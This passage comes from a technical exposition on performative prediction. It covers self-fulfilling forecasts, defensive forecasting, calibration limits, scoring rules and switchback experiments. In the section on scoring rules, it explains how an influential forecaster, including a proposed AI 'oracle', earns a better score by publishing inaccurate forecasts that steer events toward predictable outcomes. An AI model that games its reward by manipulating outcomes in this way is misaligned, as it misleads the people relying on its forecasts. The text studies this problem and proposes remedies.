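A stable point can also be a bad outcome. In the first lending example, the stable forecast produced twice as many defaults as a forecast of 0. Valid prediction sets at the stable point would accurately describe the uncertainty about borrowers, but they would not show that half of the defaults were avoidable.

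There may also be several stable points. Suppose the default rate is 5% for forecasts up to 20% and 60% for forecasts above 40%, and rises in a straight line in between. Forecasts of 5%, about 29% and 60% are all stable. If two groups of borrowers react in the same way, but the lender's first forecast is 25% for one and 35% for the other, the first group would end up at 5% and the second at 60%. A guarantee at a stable point would then depend on which one the lender reached.

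The lender may also never reach one, as with the forecasts that alternated between 10% and 30%. The allowance of Le covers the remaining distance if the model gets close, but not if it keeps cycling.

A lender can avoid the problem at L = 1 by not retraining to the stable point. The first step of Mahrous and Di Pietro's proof shows that calibrating on fresh data from a deployed model gives valid coverage for that model for any L. L matters only for extending this coverage to the stable distribution. The argument requires, as the paper assumes, that borrowers' reactions don't change over time and that the prediction sets don't affect borrowers.

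In the proof's two environments with m = 0.01, a lender could fix its forecast at 1% and always give the set {repay}. This set would be informative, and it would cover at least 98% of outcomes in both environments, because the default rate would be 2% in A and 1% in B. The forecast would be one percentage point too low in A. If the lender retrained to correct it, the default rate would rise with each new forecast, and after 98 rounds the forecast would be correct, but 99% of borrowers would default.

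## A forecast that changes the event it forecasts

A lender's forecast of defaults affects how many borrowers default, because the lender uses it to set interest rates. A public forecast can also change an event because people hear it. If a newspaper reports that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail.

If p is the published probability of an event, the response function f(p) gives the chance of the event once people have heard p. The forecast is accurate if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f. This fixed point corresponds to the stable point of a retrained credit model.

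The table gives the chance of the event under three response functions.

| Published p | Damped response | Bank run | Contrary crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |

The damped response is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. People move part of the way towards the forecast, and only p = 0.5 is accurate.

In the bank run, everyone withdraws their money if the forecast is above one half, and otherwise nobody does. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are both accurate because each is self-fulfilling. Accuracy therefore gives the newspaper no reason to prefer the forecast that keeps the bank open. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a smoother bank run in which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate.

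The contrary crowd does the opposite of what the forecast suggests. Suppose the forecast gives the probability of a traffic jam. If it is one half or lower, everyone takes the road and there is a jam. If it is higher, everyone stays home and the road is clear. Every forecast is wrong by at least one half.

### When an accurate public forecast exists

As Perdomo recounts, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts, disagreed. They showed that an accurate public forecast exists if the predicted quantity has upper and lower limits and responds to the forecast continuously, without jumps.

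The proof is short for a single probability. The difference f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0, because a chance can't be negative, and at most 0 when p = 1, because a chance can't exceed 1. If f has no jumps, the difference must equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1, and forecasting that p is accurate. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to several quantities at once.

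No forecast is accurate for the contrary crowd because its response jumps from 1 to 0. If drivers instead reacted gradually, with f(p) = 1 − p, a forecast of 50% would be accurate. So an accurate forecast can exist even when people act against it.

The theorem doesn't give a method for finding the accurate forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know the whole response function, including how far people believe the forecast. If scepticism halved the slope of the damped response, so that f(p) = 0.2 + 0.3p, the accurate forecast would fall from 50% to about 29%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

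In Palacio-Vera's model, people revise their expectations after each error. If a significant share of them act against the crowd and a correct private forecast is possible, a correct public forecast is also possible, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe it. When almost everyone follows the crowd, the main obstacle to a correct public forecast is the forecaster's credibility.

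### Calibration against an opponent

In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) required accuracy over many forecasts rather than on each one. A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and likewise for every other forecast value. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast value and how often the event happened when that value was forecast, weighted by how often the forecaster used the value.

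"Asymptotic Calibration", by Foster and Vohra, treats forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, who picks the outcomes. Nature wins if the forecaster can't randomize, for example by always picking the outcome that was forecast as less likely. A forecaster who can randomize can make the calibration score, which measures the gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, as small as they like.

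Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that a forecaster can be nearly calibrated even if outcomes depend on earlier forecasts. Suppose Nature had to announce its strategy first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster could then work out each day's probability and round it to the nearest multiple of 1/k. Over a long enough run, the calibration score would be at most about 1/k. The minimax theorem for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss implies that the forecaster can do just as well without the announcement, by choosing a strategy at random.

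But Nature must not see today's random draw before choosing today's outcome. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, state the usual assumption that the adversary sees everything except the forecaster's randomization. A crowd that hears the forecast sees the draw too. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between 40% and 60%. The contrary crowd would cause a jam after every 40% forecast and none after any 60% forecast, so neither value would be calibrated.

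### Defensive forecasting

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive forecasting*, developed a method that works even if people respond to the forecast they have just heard. It needs no randomization, but it guarantees a weaker kind of calibration. The forecaster plays against a Skeptic, who bets that the forecasts are wrong. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* explains that the method is called defensive because the forecaster is trying to defend himself against the Skeptic.

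Before each forecast, Skeptic announces a stake S(p) for every forecast p that the forecaster might make. Skeptic then gains S(p)(y − p), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A positive stake is a bet on the event and a negative stake is a bet against it. If S has no jumps, the forecaster can always prevent a gain:

1. If S(1) is at least 0, forecast 1. Skeptic is betting on the event, but y − 1 is never positive.
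2. Otherwise, if S(0) is at most 0, forecast 0. Skeptic is betting against the event, but y − 0 is never negative.
3. Otherwise, S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it equals 0 somewhere in between. Forecast that p.

The last step uses the same reasoning as the proof that an accurate public forecast exists, but here only Skeptic's stake has to be continuous. The crowd's response can be discontinuous, and the forecaster doesn't need to know how the crowd will respond.

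An algorithm called K29 calculates the stake from past errors:

S(p) = k(p, p₁)(y₁ − p₁) + k(p, p₂)(y₂ − p₂) + …

The function k, called a kernel, measures how similar two forecasts are. The stake at p is positive if past forecasts similar to p were too low on average. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes defensive forecasts as derived by correcting past mistakes.

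The choice of kernel determines which errors the method corrects. With k = 1, every past forecast counts equally, and K29 corrects only the average error. Against the contrary crowd, it forecasts 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on and is completely wrong every time, even though the average forecast and the frequency of jams are both one half.

The kernel k = 1 + pp′ adds a check on whether errors depend on the size of the forecast. Against the contrary crowd, the first ten forecasts are 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.86, 0.26, 0.60 and 0.29. They then approach 0.5, and after about 1,000 rounds they alternate between roughly 0.48 and 0.52.

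A jam still follows every forecast of 0.48, and no jam follows a forecast of 0.52. Checking the two values separately would show that both are badly wrong. But a test that varies smoothly with p gives them almost the same weight, so their errors cancel. The forecasts are calibrated in this smoothed sense, but hearing "about 50%" every morning doesn't help drivers decide whether to take the road.

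With this kernel, each forecast keeps the new error from reinforcing the errors accumulated so far. This limits two totals, the sum of the errors and the sum of each error multiplied by its forecast. The sum of their squares grows by at most 2 per round, so neither total exceeds √(2T) after T rounds. For 10,000 rounds the limit is about 141, or an average error of 0.014, whatever the crowd does.

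The same algorithm also finds the accurate forecast for the damped response. As both average errors approach 0, the mean of the forecasts must approach 0.5 and their variance must approach 0.

In the bank run example, the first round has no past errors, so the stake is 0 everywhere and step 1 selects a forecast of 1. The run then happens. Because the forecast was exactly right, the stake stays at 0, and K29 forecasts and causes a run every time. If step 2 came first, the forecast would always be 0 and no run would ever happen. The order of the two steps therefore determines whether the bank fails, although the forecasts are perfectly calibrated either way.

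### Perdomo's theorem and its limits

Perdomo uses such algorithms to produce a single prediction rule for a population whose response stays the same. Each person has features x, such as a student's attendance record. The forecast may affect the person's outcome but not their features. The method has two stages:

1. Run K29 for n rounds, publishing each forecast and observing the outcome. Save the rule that K29 used in each round to turn features into a forecast.
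2. For each new person, pick one of the n saved rules at random and publish its forecast.

To judge the result, Perdomo uses a collection C of tests. Each test c(x, p) is a weight between −1 and 1 that varies continuously with the forecast, and it can pick out a group of people. The forecaster passes if the average of c(x, p)(y − p) is close to 0, so that neither too many nor too few events happen under that weighting. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average for every test is within

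√(|C|/n) + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n)

of 0, where |C| is the number of tests. For 100 tests and δ = 0.05, this limit is about 0.21 after 10,000 rounds and 0.021 after a million.

The response to a forecast may contain jumps, unlike in the convergence results for retrained credit models. Perdomo gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to every student whose predicted chance of success is below a cutoff. A tiny change in a forecast near the cutoff can then greatly change the student's prospects.

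Perdomo also proves that, for binary events, a forecaster who passes suitable tests is performatively stable under squared loss, relative to a chosen class of rules. The outcomes look as if they were drawn at random from the published probabilities, so an observer could easily conclude that the forecaster was very good and had no influence on them.

A forecaster who passes every continuous test as closely as desired can still have the highest possible loss. In Perdomo's example, the chance of the event is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5 and p − 0.01 if it is higher. No single forecast is accurate, but a forecaster can pass these tests by choosing at random between 0.5 and a number just above it. The event then happens half the time, and the squared loss is about 0.25. A forecast of 0 would make the event happen 1% of the time and a forecast of 1 would make it happen 99% of the time,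 so either would have a loss of 0.01.

If the event is a disease, calibrated forecasts lead to 50 times as many cases as always forecasting 0. If it is graduation from school, they lead to about half as many graduates as always forecasting 1. Squared loss doesn't distinguish between always forecasting 0 and always forecasting 1, because it ignores whether the event is good or bad.

Calibration is also a weak standard when forecasts don't affect the outcome. Foster and Vohra compare three forecasters in a place where it rains every second day. One always says 50%, one correctly alternates between 0% and 100%, and one says 10% on dry days and 90% on rainy days. The first two are calibrated and the third is not, but the third is far more useful than the first, with a squared loss of 0.01 instead of 0.25.

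Foster and Vohra also report an impossibility theorem by Alvaro Sandroni. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of rounds, and anyone who knows the true probabilities passes it with probability at least 95%. Then someone who knows the test but nothing about the weather can also pass with at least that probability, whatever the weather does.

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart recommend judging forecasters by the Brier score, the average squared loss. This score is the sum of the calibration score and a measure of how well the forecasts separate days with different outcomes. It ranks the three weather forecasters sensibly but can reward inaccuracy when the forecaster influences the event.

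### Which forecasts a scoring rule rewards

A scoring rule scores a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. It is strictly proper if a forecaster who cannot influence the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting their true belief. The Brier score is strictly proper. Oesterheld and colleagues asked what happens when the forecaster knows the response function and chooses p to get the best expected score. They were motivated partly by a proposal to make advanced AI safer by building an "oracle", which would make predictions but not pursue goals of its own.

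For an event that either happens or doesn't, the expected squared loss is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term measures inaccuracy, and the second measures how uncertain the event is once people have heard the forecast. Like the lender, a forecaster with influence can reduce the second term by steering the event toward a more predictable outcome.

With the damped response, the two terms add up to 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p². The accurate forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, the highest of any forecast. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are each wrong by 20 percentage points but have a loss of only 0.20, so a forecaster paid by the Brier score would never publish the accurate forecast.

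Weaker influence also distorts the forecast. If f(p) = 0.24 + 0.2p, the accurate forecast is 30%, but the best expected score comes from publishing 23.3%, which makes the true chance 28.7%. Near an accurate forecast, a small change in p adds almost nothing to the squared gap between p and f(p), because the square of a small error is tiny. The outcome's variance, f(p)(1 − f(p)), changes roughly in proportion to the change in p, unless f is flat there or the event has a 50% chance. So a small move away from the accurate forecast, in the right direction, usually improves the expected score.

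Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, there are response functions whose only accurate forecast doesn't get the best expected score. If the rule and the response are smooth and the response is drawn at random from a broad class, then with probability 1 no accurate forecast strictly between 0 and 1 gets the best expected score.

For two outcomes and the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast p is wrong by at most α|p − 0.5|, where α is the steepest slope of the response. In the last example, this limit is 0.2 × 0.267, or 5.3 percentage points, which equals the actual error.

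Of 1,000 simulations with five outcomes and random linear responses, 948 finished within the time limit. The average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. Errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. These responses came from a simple mathematical model, so the results don't show how much influence real forecasters have.

### Proposed remedies

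If there are only two outcomes and the designer knows a limit on the slope of the response, a suitable strictly proper scoring rule can keep the error as small as desired. But the penalty for a small misreport then varies enormously between forecasts. With a slope of up to 0.6 and an error of at most 0.7 percentage points, the rule constructed by Oesterheld and colleagues penalizes a small misreport about 1,200 times as heavily near a probability of two thirds as near one half. They prove that the penalty varies exponentially under every rule with such a guarantee. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

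Such a rule can also make the forecaster prefer some accurate forecasts to others. When there are several fixed points, the rule favours either the highest or the lowest, which could mean favouring a forecast that causes a bank run.

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore suggest changing what the forecaster optimizes. As in repeated retraining, the forecaster chooses the best forecast for the probability that the last forecast produced, and ignores how the new forecast will change that probability. With the damped response, the forecasts approach 0.5. In a bank run, the first forecast determines whether the result is calm or a run. With the contrary crowd, the forecasts keep alternating between 0 and 1.

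Some forms of gradient descent and no-regret learning also lead to accurate forecasts under suitable conditions. A prediction market gives nearly accurate forecasts if each trader has little weight in it, because then no trader gains much by influencing the event.

Another group of remedies applies when someone asks experts what would happen under each possible action and then chooses an action. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that scoring one expert's forecasts can't guarantee that the decision-maker gets the best action. Later researchers proposed choosing the action at random, with some chance for every option, or letting the expert choose and paying them according to the result. *Joint Scoring Rules* instead uses several forecasters in zero-sum competition, where one forecaster's gain is another's loss. A forecaster then gains no advantage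 just by making an event easier for everyone to predict.

### What a decision-maker needs besides calibration

Calibration means that the published probabilities matched the observed frequencies on data that the forecasts helped to produce. To choose between forecasts or actions, a decision-maker also needs to know how likely the event would be under each option, and how good or bad the event is.

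*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) distinguishes forecasting an outcome from steering it. A school that correctly identifies a student as likely to drop out may provide help that keeps the student enrolled. The forecast then looks wrong even though it was useful.

One method estimates each person's chance of success under each available decision. Suppose a student has a 60% chance of graduating without tutoring and an 80% chance with it. If the school tutors all such students, a forecast of 80% is accurate but doesn't show whether tutoring makes any difference. With both estimates, the school can compare the options. If failing to graduate counts as a loss of 1 and tutoring as a loss of 0.1, the expected loss is 0.3 with tutoring and 0.4 without it. If tutoring counts as a loss of 0.25, the expected loss with tutoring rises to 0.45, and the school does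 better without it.

The same pair of estimates works for both costs and would also work for a school with different aims. Kim and Perdomo use the term "performative omnipredictor" for a model that supports near-optimal decisions for a collection of goals. They prove that one exists even when the true relation between people, decisions and outcomes is too complex to learn, provided the goals and the competing decision rules are simple enough to compute.

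Learning such a model requires data from randomly assigned decisions, for the same reason that the bank had to accept some applicants at random. The method also assumes that decisions don't change people's features, so it doesn't cover applicants who alter their records to get a better score.

A school can randomize tutoring among thousands of students, but all of a bank's depositors hear the same public forecast. To learn the response function through randomization, a researcher would need many similar banks and would have to publish alarming forecasts about some of them, which could cause the runs the research was meant to help prevent.

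## Measuring whether a system is changing its own inputs

Suppose a news site's average loss halves over a year, from 0.10 to 0.05. The site may just have fewer readers who are hard to predict, even if its engineers credit a better recommender. If those readers' share of visits fell from 20% to 10%, while average loss stayed at 0.5 on their visits and zero on all others, the change in readership accounts for the whole improvement.

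Often both things change. Suppose the share of hard visits falls from 20% to 10% and the average loss on each falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so that the overall loss drops from 0.10 to 0.04. Write p for the share of hard cases and h for the average loss on one. The drop then splits exactly into two parts:

drop in loss = (average p × drop in h) + (drop in p × average h).

The first part is skill, 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015. The second is case mix, 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045, so easier cases account for three-quarters of the improvement. With more kinds of case, the operator adds up the same two terms for each kind.

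The result depends on how the site sorts its readers. If it labels readers hard whenever it mispredicts them, a gain in skill will look like a change in mix. If readers keep their first-day labels, a hard reader who later develops settled habits will make the recommender look more skilful. The split also doesn't show why the mix changed, since hard readers may have left because of the recommender or because a rival site opened.

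### Keeping some users on a fixed policy

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users, or of whole sites, that stays on a fixed policy while everyone else gets the updates. A rival site would attract readers from both groups, so any later difference between them comes from the updates, apart from chance. The difference between the groups' average losses estimates the updates' effect.

The site can separate skill from case mix by running a crossover for a few days at the end of the year. It gives half of each group the old recommender and the other half the current one. The losses in the example above would be as follows.

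| Recommender during the year | Loss with the old recommender | Loss with the current one |
|---|---|---|
| Old (holdout) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Updated | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Switching from the earlier recommender to the current one lowers the loss by 0.02 for the holdout and 0.01 for the other readers, an average of 0.015. When both groups use the same recommender, a year of updates lowers the loss by 0.05 with the earlier recommender and 0.04 with the current one, an average of 0.045. These averages match the earlier figures for skill and case mix, but the experiment also shows that the updates caused the change in mix. The holdout's loss of 0.10 estimates what the site's loss would have been without the updates.

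Average loss per visit leaves out people who have stopped visiting, so the site should also compare how many of the original readers remain in each group. The old recommender must also stay fixed, because if it retrained on everyone's clicks, it would adapt to the changes it is used to measure.

The Netflix experiment described earlier compared viewing in two such groups. To test for a change in tastes, Netflix could give both groups the same recommender afterwards and see whether their viewing still differed.

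### Switching a whole market back and forth

A holdout gives the wrong answer if one group's treatment affects the other group. Suppose a ride-hailing company tests a new dispatch rule on half its riders, and the rule sends them cars that would otherwise have gone to the other half. If the share of failed requests falls by two percentage points among riders under the new rule and rises by two among the rest, the comparison shows a gain of four points, but using the rule for everyone would gain nothing.

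A switchback experiment avoids this by switching the whole market between policies over blocks of time. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) traces the design to studies of dairy cows around 1940, which alternated each cow's diet and compared milk yields. *Switchback Tests and Randomized Experimentation Under Network Effects at DoorDash* (Kastelman and Ramesh, 2018) reports that the food-delivery company uses switchbacks because simple comparisons between groups are often ineffective for its dispatch system.

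The main difficulty is carry-over, the effect of a policy on outcomes after the policy ends. When a dispatch rule changes, the cars are still where the previous rule left them. Suppose a company tosses a coin every four hours to choose between an old and a new rule, and the cars take two hours to settle into a new pattern. The table shows the percentage of requests that fail.

| Hour of block | Old rule, after old | Old rule, after new | New rule, after old | New rule, after new |
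|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

If the company used one rule permanently, the failure rate would be 10% with the old rule and 6% with the new one, a difference of four points. When it alternates between the rules, a plain comparison of averages gives 9.625% and 6.375%, a difference of 3.25 points, because after each switch the old rule starts with well-placed cars and the new rule starts with badly placed ones.

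Discarding the first two hours of each block gives the correct answer of four points, but leaves only 168 of the 336 hours in a two-week experiment. If the hours were independent, this would raise the standard error, the typical random error in the estimate, by about 41%.

The discarded hours also show why the new rule fails less often. In the first hour after a switch, while the cars are still where the old rule left them, the new rule fails on 8% of requests, compared with 10% under the old rule. Once the cars have moved, its failure rate falls to 6%. Half of the improvement comes from better matching, and half comes from feedback that helps riders, since the new rule leaves cars in places that make later requests easier to serve.

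### Correcting for carry-over

Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, assume that carry-over lasts at most m periods. Their estimator uses a period only if the same policy was in force then and throughout the previous m periods. For T periods, the estimated difference in loss between the new and old policies is

1/(T − m) × Σ [N(t)ℓ(t)/P(N(t) = 1) − O(t)ℓ(t)/P(O(t) = 1)],

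where the sum runs from period m + 1 to T. N(t) is 1 if the new policy was in force from period t − m to period t, and 0 otherwise, and O(t) does the same for the old policy. Dividing by these probabilities is a form of importance weighting, like counting each randomly accepted borrower 20 times.

In the dispatch example, m is 2. The last two hours of a block always qualify, and each has a weight of 2 because the coin picks each rule with probability 1/2. The first two hours qualify only if the previous block had the same rule, so they have a weight of 4. The estimator keeps about 252 of the 336 hours and is correct on average if carry-over ends within two hours.

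It also avoids a problem with discarding the start of every block. If one block always began at 8 a.m., the company would never measure the new rule during the morning rush.

Hu and Wager allow for carry-over that fades exponentially but never ends completely. They tested their methods in a ride-hailing simulator based on New York taxi records, comparing the profit from two rules for sending shared cars. The experiment used 100 blocks of 4,000 seconds, and they repeated it 100 times.

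| Discarded from each block | Bias | Standard error | 95% intervals that contained the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.64 | 2.60 | 78% |
| First 800 seconds | 0.56 | 2.69 | 92% |
| First 1,600 seconds | 0.16 | 2.88 | 90% |

Discarding a fifth of each block removed almost four-fifths of the bias and raised the standard error by only 3.5%. The standard error would have risen by about 12% if the observations had been independent, but outcomes in the same block tend to be correlated, so the number of blocks matters more than the number of seconds in each. Discarding 1,600 seconds reduced the bias more than discarding 800 did, but it added enough noise to make the average squared error slightly higher.

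Small biases matter because the real gains are small. *A Two-armed Bandit Framework for A/B Testing* cites evidence that new dispatch policies often improve results by only 0.5% to 2%. Carry-over usually hides part of such a gain. *Conservative Inference in Switchback Experiments* proves that the plain comparison underestimates the effect in a class of systems that drift back towards a normal level. Carry-over can also exaggerate a gain. If a discount leads people to order today instead of tomorrow, sales will be unusually low when the normal price returns, and the discount will look better than it is.

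### Choosing the length of a block

Longer blocks leave more usable data after each switch but give fewer independent comparisons. Bojinov and colleagues find that, when carry-over lasts m periods, the design that performs best under the worst possible outcomes has a fair coin toss every m periods, except that the first and last blocks are twice as long. If carry-over lasts two hours, a 12-hour experiment would have coin tosses at the start of hours 1, 5, 7 and 9.

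*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) found a similar trade-off in simulations based on 40 days of ride-hailing data. Switching often worked better when the new policy had little or no effect, and switching less often worked better when its effect, including carry-over, was 15%.

The operator therefore needs to know how long carry-over lasts. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) gives a test for whether policies from more than m periods ago still affect current outcomes. If the test rejects a limit of two hours, the operator can conclude that carry-over lasts longer, with a controlled risk of false rejection. If it doesn't, carry-over may still last longer than two hours, because the experiment may be too small to detect it.

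### Adding noise to predictions

An operator can also look for feedback without comparing two complete policies. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) describes adding a small random number to each prediction before the system uses it, then checking whether the model's next prediction for the same case depends on that number. Because the number is random, it can affect the next prediction only through the system's effect on its environment.

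If feedback is linear, its strength is

β = covariance(next prediction, added noise) / variance(added noise).

With β = 0.2, raising today's prediction by 1 raises the next one by 0.2. The standard error of the estimate of β is the standard deviation of the next prediction divided by the product of the added noise's standard deviation and √n, where n is the number of cases. If these standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.1, then 100,000 cases give a standard error of about 0.016, small enough to detect a β of 0.2 easily. Adding more noise would make the estimate more precise but the predictions worse.

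Wager and colleagues used about 100,000 data points from a search engine's logs to try a version for non-linear feedback. They recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, but they had added that feedback to the historical data themselves. The method estimates how predictions affect later predictions. It doesn't estimate the loss under another policy, and a positive β doesn't show that cases have become easier.

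### Watching for an unexpected shift

A sequential test checks for a change after every new case, without waiting for an experiment to end. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use a test that works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing unexpected has happened:

1. **Rank the new case.** The p-value is the share of prediction-error scores, including the new one, that are higher than the new score, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, every p-value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.
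2. **Place a bet.** The bettor starts with 1 unit of wealth and multiplies it by 1 + e(p − 0.5) after each case, choosing e = −1, 0 or 1 in advance. With e = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.
3. **Raise an alarm.** The alarm sounds when wealth reaches a threshold c. If nothing has changed, the bets neither gain nor lose on average, and the chance of ever reaching c is at most 1/c.

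With c = 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs. If a shift made every p-value 0.1 and the bettor kept e at −1, the alarm would sound after 14 cases.

The test allows for an expected shift by weighting past scores. If the news site expects hard visits to fall from 20% to 10%, each past hard visit counts half as much and each easy one 1.125 times as much. If that is the only change, the p-values behave as they would without a shift. In practice, Prinster and colleagues estimate the weights from incoming data.

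A separate test monitors only the inputs. If both tests raise an alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much for the weights to correct. If only the weighted test raises one, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. The input test is more useful to an operator worried about easier cases, because the weighted test is designed not to respond to mild changes in case mix.

The guarantee allows a shift to depend on past data, but not on their order. Earlier versions of the paper left out this condition, and the authors corrected the theorem after finding a counterexample with three observations. A system that gives recent clicks more weight than old ones can violate the condition. The version they tested is even more restrictive because it assumes independent draws from one input distribution before the shift and from another afterwards. A recommender whose updates keep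 changing its audience wouldn't satisfy that assumption.

In tests with a 1% false-alarm limit, the weighted method detected a harmful shift in medical-spending data after about 116 cases on average, compared with 537 for a method that tracked prediction-set misses directly. On bike-rental data, the averages were 190 and 603. Prinster and colleagues imposed these shifts on existing datasets, so the results show how quickly the weighted method can detect a change, but not how well it works under feedback.

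An alarm doesn't estimate counterfactual loss or identify the cause of a change. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) proposes a detector meant to distinguish changes caused by predictions from other changes, though its tests on existing datasets used artificially added feedback. Running the same sequential test on a holdout group that doesn't receive the updates would also help identify the cause. An alarm in both groups would suggest an outside cause, while an alarm only among users who received the updates would suggest that the system caused the change.

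### Slow, permanent and universal effects

An experiment can miss effects that take longer to appear than its blocks last. A switchback with four-hour blocks can measure where cars go, but not whether drivers gradually learn to work different hours. DoorDash describes a solution that combines a switchback, for effects that spread through a market, with a separate test on individual couriers, for slow learning. This adds complexity and can take longer. Assigning whole markets to different policies could capture both kinds of effect, but there are so few markets that the test might miss a real change.

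Permanent effects are harder to measure. Suppose a player runs a switchback against the unforgiving opponent from the repeated game. This opponent never cooperates again after the player's first defection, so defection looks better in the experiment, even though cooperating from the start would have given a lower loss. Discarding the start of each block doesn't help because the effect never fades. Hu and Wager assume that carry-over fades, which rules out such an opponent, as well as damage like the bent gripper.

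If an effect reaches everyone at once, there is no unaffected group to compare against. A switchback can still work if the effect fades quickly, but depositors who withdraw their money after a public warning won't return it just because the newspaper publishes a calmer forecast an hour later. The newspaper could instead compare withdrawals before and after the warning. Spang recommends such comparisons for changes to computer networks because they are easy to run, but warns that seasonal patterns can distort them. Here, the bad news that prompted the warning could have caused the withdrawals by itself.
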